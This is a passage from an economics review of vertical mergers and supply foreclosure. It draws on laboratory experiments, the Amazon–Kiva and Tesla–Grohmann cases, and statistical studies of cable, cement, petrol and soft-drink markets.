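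A supplier's owner can also keep selling to rivals but deliver a worse product. Allain, Chambolle and colleagues (2020), in *Vertical Integration as a Source of Hold-up*, studied how this threat affects a rival's investment. Their 270 participants played in groups of three, with one as an independent manufacturer and two as suppliers, while a computer played a competing manufacturer. The independent manufacturer first decides whether to invest. Each supplier then offers to leave it between 50 and 90 percent of its revenue, and it chooses one. Investing raises its earnings from 22 to 31 euros if it keeps 90 percent, but lowers them from 12 to 5 euros if it keeps 55 percent. The investment also reduces the competing manufacturer's earnings by 23 euros, so a supplier that owns the competitor would prefer that the independent manufacturer not invest.

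In the control version the merged supplier has no way to prevent it. The two suppliers should compete as before, and they did. The share of manufacturers who invested was 82 percent before the merger and 90 percent after it. In Normann's experiment, merged suppliers had a motive to raise the rival's input price because their own manufacturer gained from every increase. Here it gains only if the rival does not invest, and the rival has already decided by the time the suppliers make their offers.

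In the sabotage version, a supplier can degrade its support after the manufacturer has chosen it. This costs the supplier 5 euros and benefits the competing manufacturer by 10, so it pays only if the supplier owns that competitor. After the merger, 78 percent of suppliers who had the chance degraded their support, up from 10 percent before. Investment fell from 92 to 52 percent. In a third version, before the investment decision, one supplier can commit to leaving the manufacturer only 50 percent. After the merger, 72 percent did so, and investment fell from 82 to 32 percent.

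Much of the harm came through the supplier that had not merged, which could ask for more because its customer no longer had a good alternative. In the sabotage version, the share of revenue that manufacturers kept fell from 86 to 75 percent, although only about a quarter of them still bought from the merged supplier. An investigator who counted refusals or complaints about the merged firm's quality would find few of either. This supports the broad claim that a merger can raise rivals' costs without cutting anyone off, if the owner has a believable way to treat them badly.

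Every group played ten rounds as separate firms and then ten with the merger, so experience could account for part of the change. The control groups followed the same order and did not invest less, so experience is unlikely to explain a drop of 40 or 50 points. Participants also departed consistently from the prediction, with about a fifth of the merged suppliers passing up a profitable sabotage and half of the manufacturers investing despite the threat. Allain and colleagues suggest that some people dislike harming others and that manufacturers expected this. A company that answers to shareholders may be less reluctant to do harm, though it may also want to protect its reputation with other customers.

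### How far the results carry

In laboratory experiments, researchers decide who merges, who can see a contract and who can make a binding promise. They have no such control over real mergers, where the effect of merging is hard to separate from other differences between firms that buy their suppliers and firms that don't. But because researchers choose who merges, the results could understate the danger, since a real buyer may choose a supplier because its competitors depend on it.

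The foreclosure games also leave out most of what a merger might save. In Normann's game, the manufacturer involved in the merger gets its input at cost whether or not it merges, so the higher prices do not reflect any savings from the merger. Other experiments have found savings. Möllers summarises one that Durham published in 2000, in which two successive monopolists each added a markup, but competition among downstream firms removed this problem. In another from the same year, by Mason and Phillips, output and the benefit to consumers were higher when two suppliers had each merged with a manufacturer than when all four firms were separate.

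In these experiments, one participant makes the decisions for both parts of the merged firm and collects the profits of both. In a real company, the supplier's managers may have their own sales targets and keep serving competitors long after the owner would prefer them to stop. Participants also know exactly how much they would earn by cutting off a rival, whereas an executive has to guess how many customers would leave the rival and where they would go.

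Most of Normann's participants were undergraduates, and those in the messaging experiment earned about 14 euros. Landeo reports that students and other people behave similarly in abstract games of this kind, and that studies of higher stakes have given mixed results. The limited time and options are a bigger problem. A session lasts an hour or two. Participants cannot sue, redesign a product to avoid the input or pay a newcomer to make it, and the excluded firm needs the input as much in the last round as in the first. Allain and colleagues come closest to including innovation, but their manufacturer makes a single yes-or-no investment, with the returns listed in a table.

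In a related experiment on exclusive contracts, Landeo and Spier (2012, *Exclusive Dealing and Market Foreclosure*) added a potential entrant to a game between a seller and its buyers. When the entrant could communicate with the buyers, the buyers coordinated more often on the outcome that let the entrant in. However, the entrant was otherwise passive and had no product to develop or finance.

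## Case histories: Amazon and Kiva, Tesla and Grohmann

When Amazon stopped selling Kiva's robots to other companies, those companies needed engineers, money and several years to build a replacement. Laboratory experiments leave out these difficulties. Some companies succeeded, and the dates of the first replacements give a rough measure of how long a cutoff can hold competitors back. Tesla ended Grohmann's outside work within months of buying the firm, but there is much less evidence that this hurt other carmakers.

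### What Kiva sold

*The Proving Grounds*, an article from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, estimates that a worker filling orders in an ordinary warehouse spends about three-quarters of the time walking and a quarter taking goods off shelves. Kiva kept the workers in one place and moved the shelves. A low robot drove under a 1,000-pound shelf unit, lifted it and carried it to a packing station, where lights showed the worker which items to take. The robot then parked the unit in the most suitable part of the building and went to fetch another.

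If the robots removed all the walking, one worker could pick as many items as four. No real warehouse eliminates all walking, but the savings were large. Quiet Logistics, a Massachusetts company that stores and ships goods for clothing brands, filled its orders with a fraction of the usual workforce after it installed Kiva's system.

Kiva's customers included Staples, Saks Fifth Avenue and Gap, as Martinez (2012) reported when Amazon announced the purchase. Amazon already owned two other customers, Zappos and Diapers.com, so it could judge the robots from experience. O'Hara's *Kiva Systems looks like it is for Internal Amazon use* quotes the Boston Globe, which also listed Walgreens, Office Depot and Crate & Barrel. Almost all of these companies competed with Amazon for online shoppers. None had a second supplier, because nobody else in the United States sold a comparable system.

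### How the supply ended

Amazon (2012) announced on 19 March that it would buy Kiva for about $775 million in cash. The announcement made no promise to outside customers, but it suggested that Kiva would carry on as before. In it, Kiva's founder, Mick Mountz, looked forward to providing "even more valuable solutions in the coming years". *The technology gap left by Amazon's acquisition of Kiva Systems* (Tobe, 2016) reports that Kiva also told the market it would go on selling to other retailers. Quiet's chief executive, Bruce Welty, believed it. He welcomed Amazon's commitment to continued support and called the acquisition a "tremendous validation" of his strategy (Whiting, *Amazon's Kiva buy gains Quiet validation*).

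Amazon then said almost nothing about Kiva for two years. Analysts asked about it on earnings calls, got no answer and gave up. Kiva stopped advertising and exhibiting at trade shows. The Boston Globe reported that by December 2013 Kiva had announced no new customers since the purchase and much of its sales staff had left, while it went on hiring engineers and manufacturing workers. One customer, who did not want his name used, told O'Hara, "I'm planning now for life without Kiva," though he expected Amazon to support his robots for several years.

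Amazon first stated its policy clearly in March 2014, when a senior manager told the trade publication SCDigest that the company had reviewed the policy and would keep Kiva for its own use, with another review in about two years. SCDigest's *Amazon will not Make Kiva Systems Available to General Market* (2014) also reports that Kiva's programmers had rewritten its software to fit Amazon's systems, and that Kiva had dropped its plans for markets that didn't interest Amazon, such as health care products. Even if Amazon had resumed sales in 2014, outsiders would have been buying a product that Kiva no longer designed for them.

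Companies that already had the robots were in an awkward position, because a Kiva warehouse can grow only by adding more Kiva robots. In July 2014 an executive of the clothing group VF said in a comment on SCDigest's article that Amazon would sell his company spare parts but not complete replacement robots, although it had earlier told VF otherwise. This is only one reader's comment, but it fits what other customers reported.

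Amazon renamed Kiva Systems to Amazon Robotics in 2015 (DC Velocity, *Kiva Systems to be renamed Amazon Robotics*). Tobe dates the end of outside business to April 2015 and says Amazon encouraged companies interested in the robots to send their goods to its own warehouses, where its robots would handle them. Support seems to have lasted longer than Tobe suggests, since Wulfraat (2016) wrote in May 2016 that outside clients would lose it at an undisclosed future date. New customers lost access in practice in 2012. Existing customers had contracts that delayed the cutoff but could not prevent it. They lost the chance to expand around 2014 but still had some support for their old machines in 2016.

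### Quiet Logistics builds a replacement

Welty and his partners had built Quiet around Kiva's robots. In 2014 Amazon told Quiet that it could not use the robots after its agreement ran out, according to TechTarget's *How Amazon launched the warehouse robotics industry*. Quiet had promised its clients certain volumes and speeds, as Welty explained in RoboticsTomorrow's *Interview with Bruce Welty, co-founder of Locus Robotics* (2017), and could not keep those promises without robots. It looked for another supplier and found none.

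Early that year Quiet hired roboticists and engineers to design its own machine. They had a prototype within a year and a working system within two, according to the Daily Herald's *How Amazon triggered a robot arms race*. Quiet then turned the project into a separate company, Locus Robotics, which raised $8 million from venture investors. Amazon still supported outside installations for most of the time Quiet spent building its system, so Quiet probably lost more potential growth than output.

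Locus designed a different kind of robot, much smaller than Kiva's, that carries a bin and a touch screen on a stand. A person still takes the goods from the shelves, and the robot carries them to the packing station. The design saves less walking than Kiva's, but a company can use it in an existing warehouse with its existing management software. Wulfraat, who interviewed Welty about what Quiet had learned from running Kiva's system, considered the Locus robot the more advanced technology, but his judgement relies heavily on the account of Welty, who was selling it.

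The second well-known replacement came from 6 River Systems, which former Kiva employees started in 2015, according to Contreras in *Kiva Systems Founders Share Company's Story at Robotics Invest Event in Boston*. SCDigest had noted a year earlier that nearly all of Kiva's senior executives were still at Amazon, and that buyers usually keep such people under contract for about three years. If Kiva's executives had contracts of that length, they would have been free to leave in 2015. Amazon owned Kiva's robots and patents but could not make its employees stay indefinitely. In 2019 the e-commerce software company Shopify bought 6 River for $450 million, more than half of what Amazon had paid for Kiva.

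How long the gap lasted depended on who was buying and where. By April 2016 GreyOrange, an Indian company with more than 300 employees, was supplying large Indian online retailers with a system that Tobe found "strikingly similar" to Kiva's. The Swiss firm Swisslog also had a shelf-carrying robot, but sold it only in Europe. American buyers got their first real choice that same month at MODEX, a trade show in Atlanta, where Tobe counted several startups with something to offer. Not all of them were ready; 6 River had a booth but no picture of its product. pbokelly's *How Amazon Triggered a Robot Arms Race* (2016) quotes Bloomberg as saying that June that a handful of startups had taken four years to be ready to replace Kiva.

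In mid-2016, Locus robots were working only in Quiet's own warehouses, with trials planned at three large retailers. IndustryWeek's *Amazon's Robot War Keeps Spreading* reported in April 2017 that Locus was selling to other companies. An American retailer that wanted a robot that had already been used outside its maker's own warehouses therefore had to wait about five years after Amazon announced its purchase of Kiva.

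Keith Shaw, a robotics analyst quoted by TechTarget, says the entire autonomous robot sector formed because of Amazon's purchase. The timing supports him, and so does the theory that buyers who lose the same supplier become an attractive market for a new one. But Tobe also points to cheaper sensors and cameras, which would have drawn in new firms anyway. If Kiva had stayed independent and kept selling, some of the newcomers might have struggled to compete with it. Others might have appeared sooner, because Kiva staff would have been free to leave earlier.

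### Did Amazon need every robot?

Amazon said its own warehouses used everything Kiva could make. If so, the cutoff was a side effect of Amazon's growth, and a buyer that needed fewer robots would have kept selling them to other companies.

The early numbers support the explanation. Gilmore (2013), the editor of SCDigest, quoted a former Kiva employee who said that the company had made about 6,000 robots and that Amazon was ordering 18,000. Amazon's *2014 Annual Report* also gives 109 fulfilment centres, up from 13 in 2005. During such a shortage, each robot sold to Gap would leave one fewer for Amazon's warehouses, so Amazon would refuse the sale even if Gap were in a different line of business. In the vertical arithmetic described earlier, the profit given up on the input falls to zero or below, so the refusal pays even if no customers leave a rival.

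The table shows how many robots Amazon had in its own warehouses. The 2014 figure comes from SCDigest's *Jeff Bezos Puts Hard Numbers Behind Plans for Kiva Systems Robots* (2014), and the 2025 figure from FreightWaves' *Amazon robots are on course to outnumber its human workers* (2025).

| Date | Robots in Amazon's warehouses | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2014 | about 1,300, in 3 centres | SCDigest |
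| End of 2014 | 15,000, in 10 US centres | DC Velocity |
| May 2016 | more than 30,000, in 17 centres | Wulfraat |
| 2020 | more than 200,000 | TechTarget |
| 2025 | 1 million, across more than 300 sites | FreightWaves |
| April 2026 | more than 1 million | Amazon |

In mid-2014, two years after the purchase, Amazon was running about 1,300 robots, far fewer than Kiva had made as an independent company. That is hard to reconcile with its manager's statement to SCDigest in March that Amazon's needs took up all of Kiva's capacity. Kiva may have been stockpiling robots for the autumn, when the number Amazon was running jumped more than tenfold. Or the bottleneck may have been designing and installing systems, since the manager spoke of capacity to deploy robots as well as to make them. But outsiders could not have checked the claim at the time, and supplying a few replacement robots to a customer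 like VF would hardly have delayed Amazon's plans.

Later numbers further weaken the explanation that Amazon refused outside customers because of a shortage of robots. Amazon went from 15,000 robots to a million in about a decade, so it could have made some for others. SCDigest asked in 2014 whether Amazon had any incentive to invest in the capacity to do so. Gilmore suspected that the real purpose of the purchase was to reserve Kiva's output for Amazon, and thought it no coincidence that this also kept the robots from competitors. A shortage can therefore explain the first two or three years of refusals but not the following decade, when the refusals mattered less because outsiders had other suppliers.

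A third motive fits Amazon's conduct about as well. Amazon stores and ships goods for other merchants, and it may have stopped selling Kiva's robots so that those merchants would buy this service instead. After 2015, a merchant that wanted Kiva-style service could get it only by using Amazon's warehouses. In 2013 Gilmore had thought that selling such a service was the most logical use of Kiva, because revenue from selling robots would be tiny for a company with $61 billion in sales. Withdrawing the robots most directly hurt other warehouse companies, such as Quiet, that competed for the same merchants.

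The robots' value to Amazon is uncertain. TechTarget reports that they cut costs by "up to 20%", without stating which costs, and repeats Amazon's own figure that they let it store 40 percent more goods in the same space. Neither number comes from a comparison between similar warehouses with and without robots, so they are better evidence of an advantage than of its size. The advantage was still large enough for Amazon to keep buying robots. Rian Whitton, an analyst quoted by TechTarget, estimated that nearly half of the world's mobile robots worked in Amazon's fulfilment centres in 2020.

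In April 2026 Amazon told its shareholders that buying Kiva had accelerated its work on robotics, and that it would explore building robots for other industrial and consumer customers. If it sells them, outsiders will be able to buy from Kiva's successor again, 14 years after the purchase. Amazon's rivals have meanwhile obtained robots elsewhere.

A firm that bought an AI software tool and closed it to others would have a weaker shortage defence, because copying software for one more customer costs almost nothing. The defence would still apply to the computing power that runs the tool.

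### Tesla takes over Grohmann

Grohmann Engineering, based in Prüm, Germany, designed automated production lines for factories. Besides Tesla, its clients included the carmakers BMW and Daimler, the parts maker Bosch, the chip maker Intel and the health care companies Abbott and Roche, according to DW's *Grohmann ousted at Tesla* (2017). Grohmann had also helped Daimler and BMW build production facilities for electric-car batteries, according to Fortune's *How Tesla Is Trying to Avoid Labor Unrest in Germany* (2017), so its lines mattered to Tesla's competitors in the field where Tesla was ahead.

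Tesla announced its purchase of Grohmann in November 2016 and completed it on 3 January 2017. It paid $109.5 million in cash, according to Tesla's *10-Q* (2017), its quarterly report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It also agreed to pay up to $25.8 million if the recipients, whom the report does not name, stayed for three years. Tesla cancelled that condition within the first quarter of 2017 and paid the full amount, for a total of $135.3 million.

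Klaus Grohmann, the 74-year-old founder, left on 31 March. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters he had clashed with Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, who wanted the firm to concentrate on Tesla at the expense of its older clients. DW, which carried the Reuters report, quotes Grohmann as saying he had not lost interest in working, though confidentiality clauses kept him from saying more. Tesla called the departure a mutual decision and part of his retirement, but also linked its timing to "the change in focus to Tesla projects".

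As with Kiva, the early signals were reassuring. In November 2016 Musk promised to honour Grohmann's existing contracts with carmakers and to be as useful as possible to the rest of the industry. The head of the works council, Grohmann's elected staff body, said employees were told that everything would stay the same. Electrek, citing local news, reported that by the following spring Tesla was ending all the outside relationships and, according to the works council, cancelling orders that clients had already placed. Grohmann also began talks with some clients about compensation.

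Grohmann's workers also had reason to worry, because a firm that serves only its owner has no other clients to fall back on if the owner's plans change. Tesla raised pay by 150 euros a month and offered each employee stock options worth 10,000 euros, along with a five-year job guarantee.

### Why Tesla dropped the clients

Tesla was about to start making the Model 3, its first mass-market car. Tesla's *TSLA Update Letter 2016 4Q* (2017) set a target of more than 5,000 cars a week by the end of 2017 and 10,000 a week in 2018. Grohmann was building the production lines for the car's inverters, which convert the battery's current for the motor. Those lines were due to ship in late May, little more than a month before production was supposed to begin.

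A rough calculation suggests that Tesla had good reason to drop Grohmann's outside clients to speed up Model 3 production, whether or not this hurt BMW. Electrek's *Tesla breaks down its $135 million acquisition of Grohmann Engineering* (2017) reports that engineering services brought in $22.4 million in the first quarter of 2017 and cost $14.9 million to provide. The difference was $7.5 million, or about $30 million over a full year at the same pace. At 5,000 cars a week and a price of $35,000, the Model 3 would bring in $175 million a week. If Tesla earned even 10 percent on each car, reaching full production two weeks earlier would have been worth $35 million, more than Grohmann's outside work would have earned in a year.

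Tesla would have gained little from hurting BMW in 2017 in any case, because a firm gains from a rival's lost customers only if it can serve them. Tesla could not make cars fast enough for the customers it already had, so a BMW buyer who switched that year would have had to wait. At the end of March, Tesla held $616 million in deposits on orders and reservations.

Tesla also dropped all of Grohmann's other clients, including Intel and Roche, which do not make cars. A firm that only wanted to weaken its competitors could have kept those two and their revenue. Kiva likewise gave up health care products, a market in which Amazon had shown little interest. One would expect a buyer that wants the supplier's entire capacity to cut off customers that pose no threat along with its competitors.

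The case for foreclosure rests on long-term effects. Factory equipment takes years to design, install and adjust, so a carmaker that lost its machine builder in 2017 would have felt most of the effect around 2019 or 2020, when Tesla expected to have far more cars to sell. Tesla valued Grohmann's customer relationships at only $3.2 million, about 3 percent of the purchase price. The low figure may reflect a plan to drop those customers, but Tesla would have dropped them whether it wanted Grohmann's engineers to work only for Tesla or wanted to hurt rival carmakers.

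### The complaint from Daimler

Michael Brecht, the head of Daimler's works council, said in January 2020 that Tesla's purchase of Grohmann had slowed Daimler's battery production. Daimler had hired Grohmann to help it build up its own battery manufacturing, and Brecht told the German magazine *Manager Magazin* that losing the firm was one reason Daimler was struggling to meet demand. *Tesla's Acquisition Of Grohmann Is Now Impacting Mercedes-Benz* (Loveday, 2020) presents this as an admission by the carmaker. But Brecht spoke for the employees, and the company itself said that its plans for the EQC, its electric SUV, had not changed.

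Days earlier, other reports had blamed a shortage of batteries from LG Chem, the Korean supplier. Both explanations can be true, because LG Chem supplied the batteries and Grohmann's machines assemble batteries into packs. If LG Chem's batteries were in short supply, better assembly lines would not have produced many more cars.

Brecht's claim is plausible but hard to weigh. He gave Tesla's purchase as one cause among several, and Loveday reports no estimate of how many packs or months Daimler lost. Brecht also had a stake in the matter, since battery assembly inside Daimler would create work for the employees he represented. And Daimler could have hired another machine builder in the nearly three years since Tesla dropped the outside clients, though it may have had to start again on lines that Grohmann had half finished. Quiet, a far smaller company, had needed only about two years to develop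 a working robot from nothing. BMW would make a useful comparison because it had also used Grohmann for battery production. If losing the firm did serious damage, BMW's output should have suffered at about the same time.

Without such a comparison, the Grohmann case shows that supply stopped and that Tesla wanted the capacity. It is weak evidence that competitors lost sales, and even weaker evidence that those sales went to Tesla.

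### Suppliers that kept selling

Kiva and Grohmann are famous because their new owners, Amazon and Tesla, stopped selling to other companies. Takeovers get little coverage when the supplier keeps serving everyone, so well-known cases will exaggerate how often buyers cut off their competitors.

Midea, a Chinese maker of household appliances, completed its takeover of the German robot maker KUKA in January 2017, the same month Tesla closed its purchase of Grohmann. KUKA's robots weld and assemble cars in many of the German factories that Grohmann had served, and KUKA went on selling to them. Midea had agreed before the takeover to keep KUKA independent for several years and to protect its customers' data. It also had little to gain from a cutoff, because carmakers do not compete with an appliance maker. The case shows that supply can continue after a change of owner, but it is weak evidence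 about what happens when the new owner's competitors are the supplier's main customers.

KUKA also owned 96 percent of Swisslog, which helped end Kiva's monopoly with one of the first alternatives to Kiva's shelf-carrying robot. Swisslog, like KUKA, kept selling on the open market after Midea's takeover.

Shopify's purchase of 6 River is a closer test because Shopify, like Amazon before it, was building its own warehouse network, and some of 6 River's customers ran competing ones. Yet 6 River kept selling its robots to other warehouse operators, and Shopify sold the company to the British online grocer Ocado in 2023. Cutting those operators off would have gained Shopify little, because by 2019 they could have turned to Locus or several other suppliers.

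A buyer can also end a supplier's sales when it does not compete with the supplier's customers. In 2013 Google bought Industrial Perception, a leader in software that helps robots recognise and grasp objects. Three years later Erik Nieves, a robotics entrepreneur, told Tobe that the firm's technology was "no longer visible to the market", and he blamed its disappearance for holding back robots that unload trucks. Google did not run warehouses or sell trucking services, so it had no competitors to weaken by withdrawing the product. It had other plans for the people and the technology, though an outsider who saw only that the product was gone might have taken this for foreclosure.

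A comparable purchase took place in chip manufacturing in 2013, when ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon, bought the American firm Cymer. Cymer made the light sources inside those machines and also supplied Nikon and Canon, ASML's only competitors in that business. ASML wanted Cymer mainly to speed up work on a new generation of light source, much as Tesla wanted Grohmann for the Model 3. Unlike Tesla, ASML kept the existing business running, and Cymer went on supplying both competitors. Nikon and Canon could also buy light sources from Gigaphoton, a Japanese firm, so cutting them off would mostly have sent their orders to Cymer's main rival.

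## Statistical studies of vertical mergers

Cases like Kiva and Grohmann cannot show how often a company that buys a supplier then cuts off rivals. Economists have tried to measure this by comparing firms whose supplier merged with firms whose supplier did not, using data on many mergers or on many local markets within one industry.

### When a supplier merges with a customer's competitor

Boehm and Sonntag (2019), in *Vertical Integration and Foreclosure*, ran the broadest test. They used FactSet Revere, a commercial database of supplier, customer and competitor relationships compiled from company filings, press releases and similar sources. It covers about 180,000 firms from 2003 to 2016. They combined it with a database of mergers and found 3,000 full takeovers, 201 of them between a supplier and its customer.

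Any takeover can end some of a supplier's relationships with other customers, for instance because the new owner reorganises the business. Boehm and Sonntag therefore compared customers that compete with the new owner against those that do not. The owner has a reason to withhold supply only from its competitors, so if their relationships with the supplier end more often, that points to foreclosure. After Tesla bought Grohmann, it dropped carmakers and other clients alike, so by this method the takeover would not count as evidence of foreclosure.

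In an average year, 22 percent of the supply relationships in the data ended. The rate hardly changed when the supplier merged with a firm that did not compete with the customer, but rose by a further 18 percentage points when it merged with one that did. That estimate is imprecise, with a range of roughly 7 to 30 points, because only 199 relationships were in this second group. Of these, 102 ended by the following year. If the estimate is right, about 36 of the 102 would have survived a merger with a non-competitor, and the other 66 would have ended anyway.

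The extra breaks could have causes other than foreclosure. A supplier that plans to leave a market may sell itself to a customer that cannot do without it, so the coming break causes the merger. A single event may also cause both the merger and the break. For example, a customer that makes a technical advance requiring a specially designed part may buy the supplier and also drive its own competitor out of business.

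To deal with the first possibility, Boehm and Sonntag looked for takeovers that had little to do with the supplier's own plans. When investors pull a lot of money out of a mutual fund, the fund has to sell shares. The share prices of the companies it holds then fall for a while, even if the companies are sound, which makes them cheaper to buy. About a third of the mergers between a supplier and a customer's competitor followed such an episode. In a separate check, they kept only suppliers whose sales had been growing, since these were unlikely to be abandoning products.

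To test the second possibility, the researchers looked at mergers that were rumoured or announced but never completed. If some outside event had caused both the merger and the break, customers should have left after these failed deals too. The table shows how many percentage points a merger with a customer's competitor added to the chance of a break in each test. It gives ranges because the estimates depend on which other firm characteristics the researchers held constant.

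| Mergers included | Added chance of a break |
|---|---|
| All completed mergers | 15 to 18 points |
| Mergers that followed forced selling by mutual funds | 20 to 26 points |
| Mergers of suppliers with growing sales | 21 to 39 points |
| Rumoured or abandoned mergers | 2 to 3 points, not distinguishable from zero |

The failed deals are an imperfect comparison, because the firms may have abandoned the deals for reasons that also kept their customers loyal. But the effect was larger when the supplier had fewer competitors, as foreclosure theory predicts. The estimates imply an increase of 56 points if the database listed no competitors for the supplier, and about 26 points if it listed ten.

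Customers that lost a supplier this way also lost sales, though only temporarily. Sales fell by about 13 percent at firms with no other supplier in the same broad industry and by about 7 percent at firms with three alternatives. Greater efficiency at the merged firm probably does not explain these losses, because it should also have hurt competitors that had never bought from the supplier, and their sales did not change significantly. Boehm and Sonntag did not trace which firms gained the lost sales, so their results do not show whether the merged firm did.

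They also looked at takeovers of suppliers by their customers to see which customer was the buyer. A customer was more likely to be the buyer if one of its competitors used the same supplier. The chance was 1.7 percentage points higher, which is more than half the average chance of about 3 percent. They read this as a sign that foreclosure may motivate some takeovers. The pattern could also arise because competing customers often make up the supplier's main market, and a firm in that market has the most to gain from designing products with the supplier.

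When a supply relationship ends after a merger, that does not prove the merged firm refused to sell. In 2007 the disk-drive maker Western Digital bought Komag, which made the platters inside the drives and had also supplied the competing drive makers Seagate, Maxtor and Hitachi. A Western Digital executive promised to deliver the volumes in existing contracts but expected that those customers might order much less, and the relationships ended. Boehm and Sonntag think that in many of their cases the customer may have left by choice, perhaps because staying would have revealed its plans to a competitor. The published version of their study (2021) lists foreclosure, rising input costs for rivals and "self-foreclosure" as possible explanations. AI developers could face the same choice if a competitor bought a tool that handled their code, and might leave before the new owner refused them anything.

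The data contain no prices, so they cannot show whether consumers were worse off. They also cover mostly large firms and their most important relationships. If a merged supplier kept serving a rival on worse terms, the relationship would still count as intact.

### Cable television

Economists have studied cable television more than any other industry, because the United States had thousands of separate local cable markets and only some cable operators owned channels. In *Vertical Integration, Market Foreclosure, and Consumer Welfare in the Cable Television Industry* (2001), Chipty compared 1,919 local cable systems as they were in 1991. Two of the largest operators, TCI and Comcast, partly owned the shopping channel QVC. Only 6 percent of their systems carried its rival, the Home Shopping Network (HSN), compared with 28 percent of all systems. After Chipty adjusted for size, income and other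 local characteristics, systems whose operator owned QVC were more than 30 percentage points more likely to carry QVC.

This is customer foreclosure, because a channel that could not get onto the local cable system had no other way to reach the homes on that system. HSN claimed it could not survive without access to TCI's systems, but it did survive, and QVC's owner bought it in 2017.

Chipty also found benefits. Operators that owned basic channels, which are included in the standard subscription, offered about one more basic channel than other operators, with less duplication, and signed up more households. Operators that owned premium film channels offered fewer channels at higher prices but sold cheaper basic packages. Chipty estimated that, taking the whole service into account, consumers were slightly better off where the operator owned channels, though the difference was too small to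 rule out chance. The study compares operators at one point in time, so it cannot fully separate the effect of ownership from other ways TCI and Comcast differed from the rest. A cable operator that carries its own shopping channel may drop a second one simply because few viewers want two.

Crawford, Lee and colleagues (2018) tried to separate these motives in *The Welfare Effects of Vertical Integration in Multichannel Television Markets* by studying regional sports networks, the channels that show local teams' games. Cable companies owned many of these channels and competed with the satellite companies DirecTV and Dish for viewers. A fan who wants to watch the local team has no good substitute, so the channels are an input that a rival cannot easily replace.

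The researchers used viewing and subscription data from 2000 to 2010 to estimate how much households valued each channel and how much profit a distributor would earn by carrying it. They then looked for channel owners whose choices didn't match those profits. Cable companies carried their own sports channels even in distant areas where few people cared about the team and an unrelated distributor might not have carried them. This suggested that the companies counted 79 cents of every dollar their channel earned when they set prices and chose channels. In Philadelphia and San Diego, the cable owners withheld their sports channels from both satellite companies, which would have lost them money unless they gave full weight to the subscribers their cable business would gain.

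One weakness of the laboratory experiments is that one person runs the whole merged firm. These results suggest that real divisions cooperate imperfectly on prices, but the sports channels acted as if they cared fully about harming their owner's rivals. The evidence on the channels comes only from Philadelphia and San Diego, because federal rules required cable companies to sell competitors access to most of the channels they owned. The channels in those two cities were exempt because they travelled over ground lines.

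Crawford and colleagues then simulated a merger between a cable company and each of 26 sports channels. With the federal rules in force, the merger removed a markup, which lowered cable bills by an average of 67 cents a month, or 1.2 percent, and more systems carried the channel. Without the rules, the owner cut off the satellite companies in 4 of the 26 cases. In the other 22, the satellite companies paid 18 percent more for the channel. Consumers still gained on average, but the gain was close to zero where the owner cut off its rivals.

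Cutting satellite companies off from the channel was profitable only if the cable company's lines reached more than about 85 percent of households in the channel's region. A cable company with less coverage would have lost satellite fees across the whole region, but it could not have signed up many of the fans who left satellite because they lived beyond its lines.

Evidence on ordinary channels is more reassuring. *AT&T/Time Warner and Antitrust Policy Toward Vertical Mergers* (Crawford, Lee and colleagues, 2019) reports that Dennis Carlton, an economist working for AT&T, examined three earlier changes in ownership and found that the fees for the channels involved had not risen. One was Comcast's purchase of NBCUniversal, and a separate study of that deal by George Ford reached a similar conclusion. But the US government had limited how Comcast could treat other distributors as a condition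 of the deal, which may be why the fees stayed level. Most channels are also easier to replace than the home team's games.

### Cement, petrol and soft drinks

Ready-mixed concrete hardens within hours, so its makers compete in small local markets, and many of them belong to the companies that supply their cement. In *Cementing Relationships* (2007), Ali Hortaçsu and Chad Syverson followed American cement and concrete plants over several decades and found little sign of foreclosure. As cement companies came to own more of a market's concrete plants, prices fell, output rose and new firms entered as often as before. Integrated plants were more productive, mainly because a company with many concrete plants in one area can coordinate its deliveries better. Companies with equally large local concrete operations but no cement plant were just as productive.

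Justine Hastings and Richard Gilbert found a different result for petrol. They studied mergers on the American West Coast that gave refiners more petrol stations of their own. Refiners also sell petrol wholesale to independent stations, and wholesale prices rose where a merger put a refiner into closer competition with those stations. The independents could still buy petrol but paid more for it, a harm that would not show up in a count of broken supply relationships.

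A merger can also raise prices without any intention to weaken a rival. In 2010 Coca-Cola and PepsiCo bought their largest American bottlers, which also bottled drinks for a competitor, Dr Pepper Snapple. The mergers removed a markup on Coke and Pepsi but not on Dr Pepper. *The Competitive Impact of Vertical Integration by Multiproduct Firms* (Luco and Marshall, 2020) found that prices fell for the drinks that had lost a markup and rose for the other drinks the merged firms sold. An earlier draft, *Vertical Integration with Multiproduct Firms* (Luco and Marshall, 2017), estimated the fall at 1.4 percent and the rise at 3.9 percent, so prices rose on average.

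The bottler's incentives explain the increase. Suppose it earned 10 cents on a bottle of either drink before the merger, and now earns 30 cents on a Coke because it also collects Coca-Cola's profit. It now gains 20 cents when a customer switches from Dr Pepper to Coke, so it raises the price of Dr Pepper. A cloud company that sells its own AI model alongside a competitor's could have the same incentive to raise the price of the competitor's model.

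### Why reviewers disagree

In *Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries* (2007), Lafontaine and Slade reviewed 25 years of studies and concluded that vertical integration benefits consumers as well as the firms in most circumstances. Their review and a 2005 survey by James Cooper and three other economists became the standard support for the view that vertical mergers are usually harmless. When American officials proposed new guidelines for such mergers in 2020, several commentators cited the surveys to argue for a lenient approach.

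In response, *Evaluating the Evidence on Vertical Mergers* (Beck and Scott Morton, 2020) re-examined the studies behind the surveys. The published article (Beck and Scott Morton, 2021) also covers research from the decade after the surveys. Beck and Scott Morton found the evidence "decidedly mixed" and concluded that it does not justify presuming that most vertical mergers are harmless.

Part of the disagreement is about which studies count. Lafontaine and Slade's review covered both when firms choose to bring a transaction in-house and what happens to prices, output and investment afterward. Studies of when firms do this often find that they buy a supplier where contracts are hard to write or enforce. This is good evidence that the purchase saves the firm trouble, but little evidence of whether customers or competitors benefit.

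Reviewers can also read the same result in opposite ways. Chipty found that integrated operators excluded rival channels and that consumers were no worse off. A reviewer focused on consumer welfare would consider this harmless, while one worried about the survival of independent suppliers would not. Crawford and colleagues found an average gain for consumers and a loss for every group of satellite rivals. Consumers might also lose if those losses eventually led the satellite companies to invest less, but the model can't capture this effect because it holds investment fixed.

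The choice of industries also affects the results. Researchers study markets with good data, and many of these markets are regulated or involve a simple product sold in separate local areas. A study of cable channels will find few cutoffs if regulations forbid them. Competition agencies may also have blocked or discouraged some of the most harmful mergers before anyone could study them. This effect is probably modest in the United States, where the agencies took only 46 actions against vertical mergers from 1994 to 2013, by a count that Boehm and Sonntag cite.

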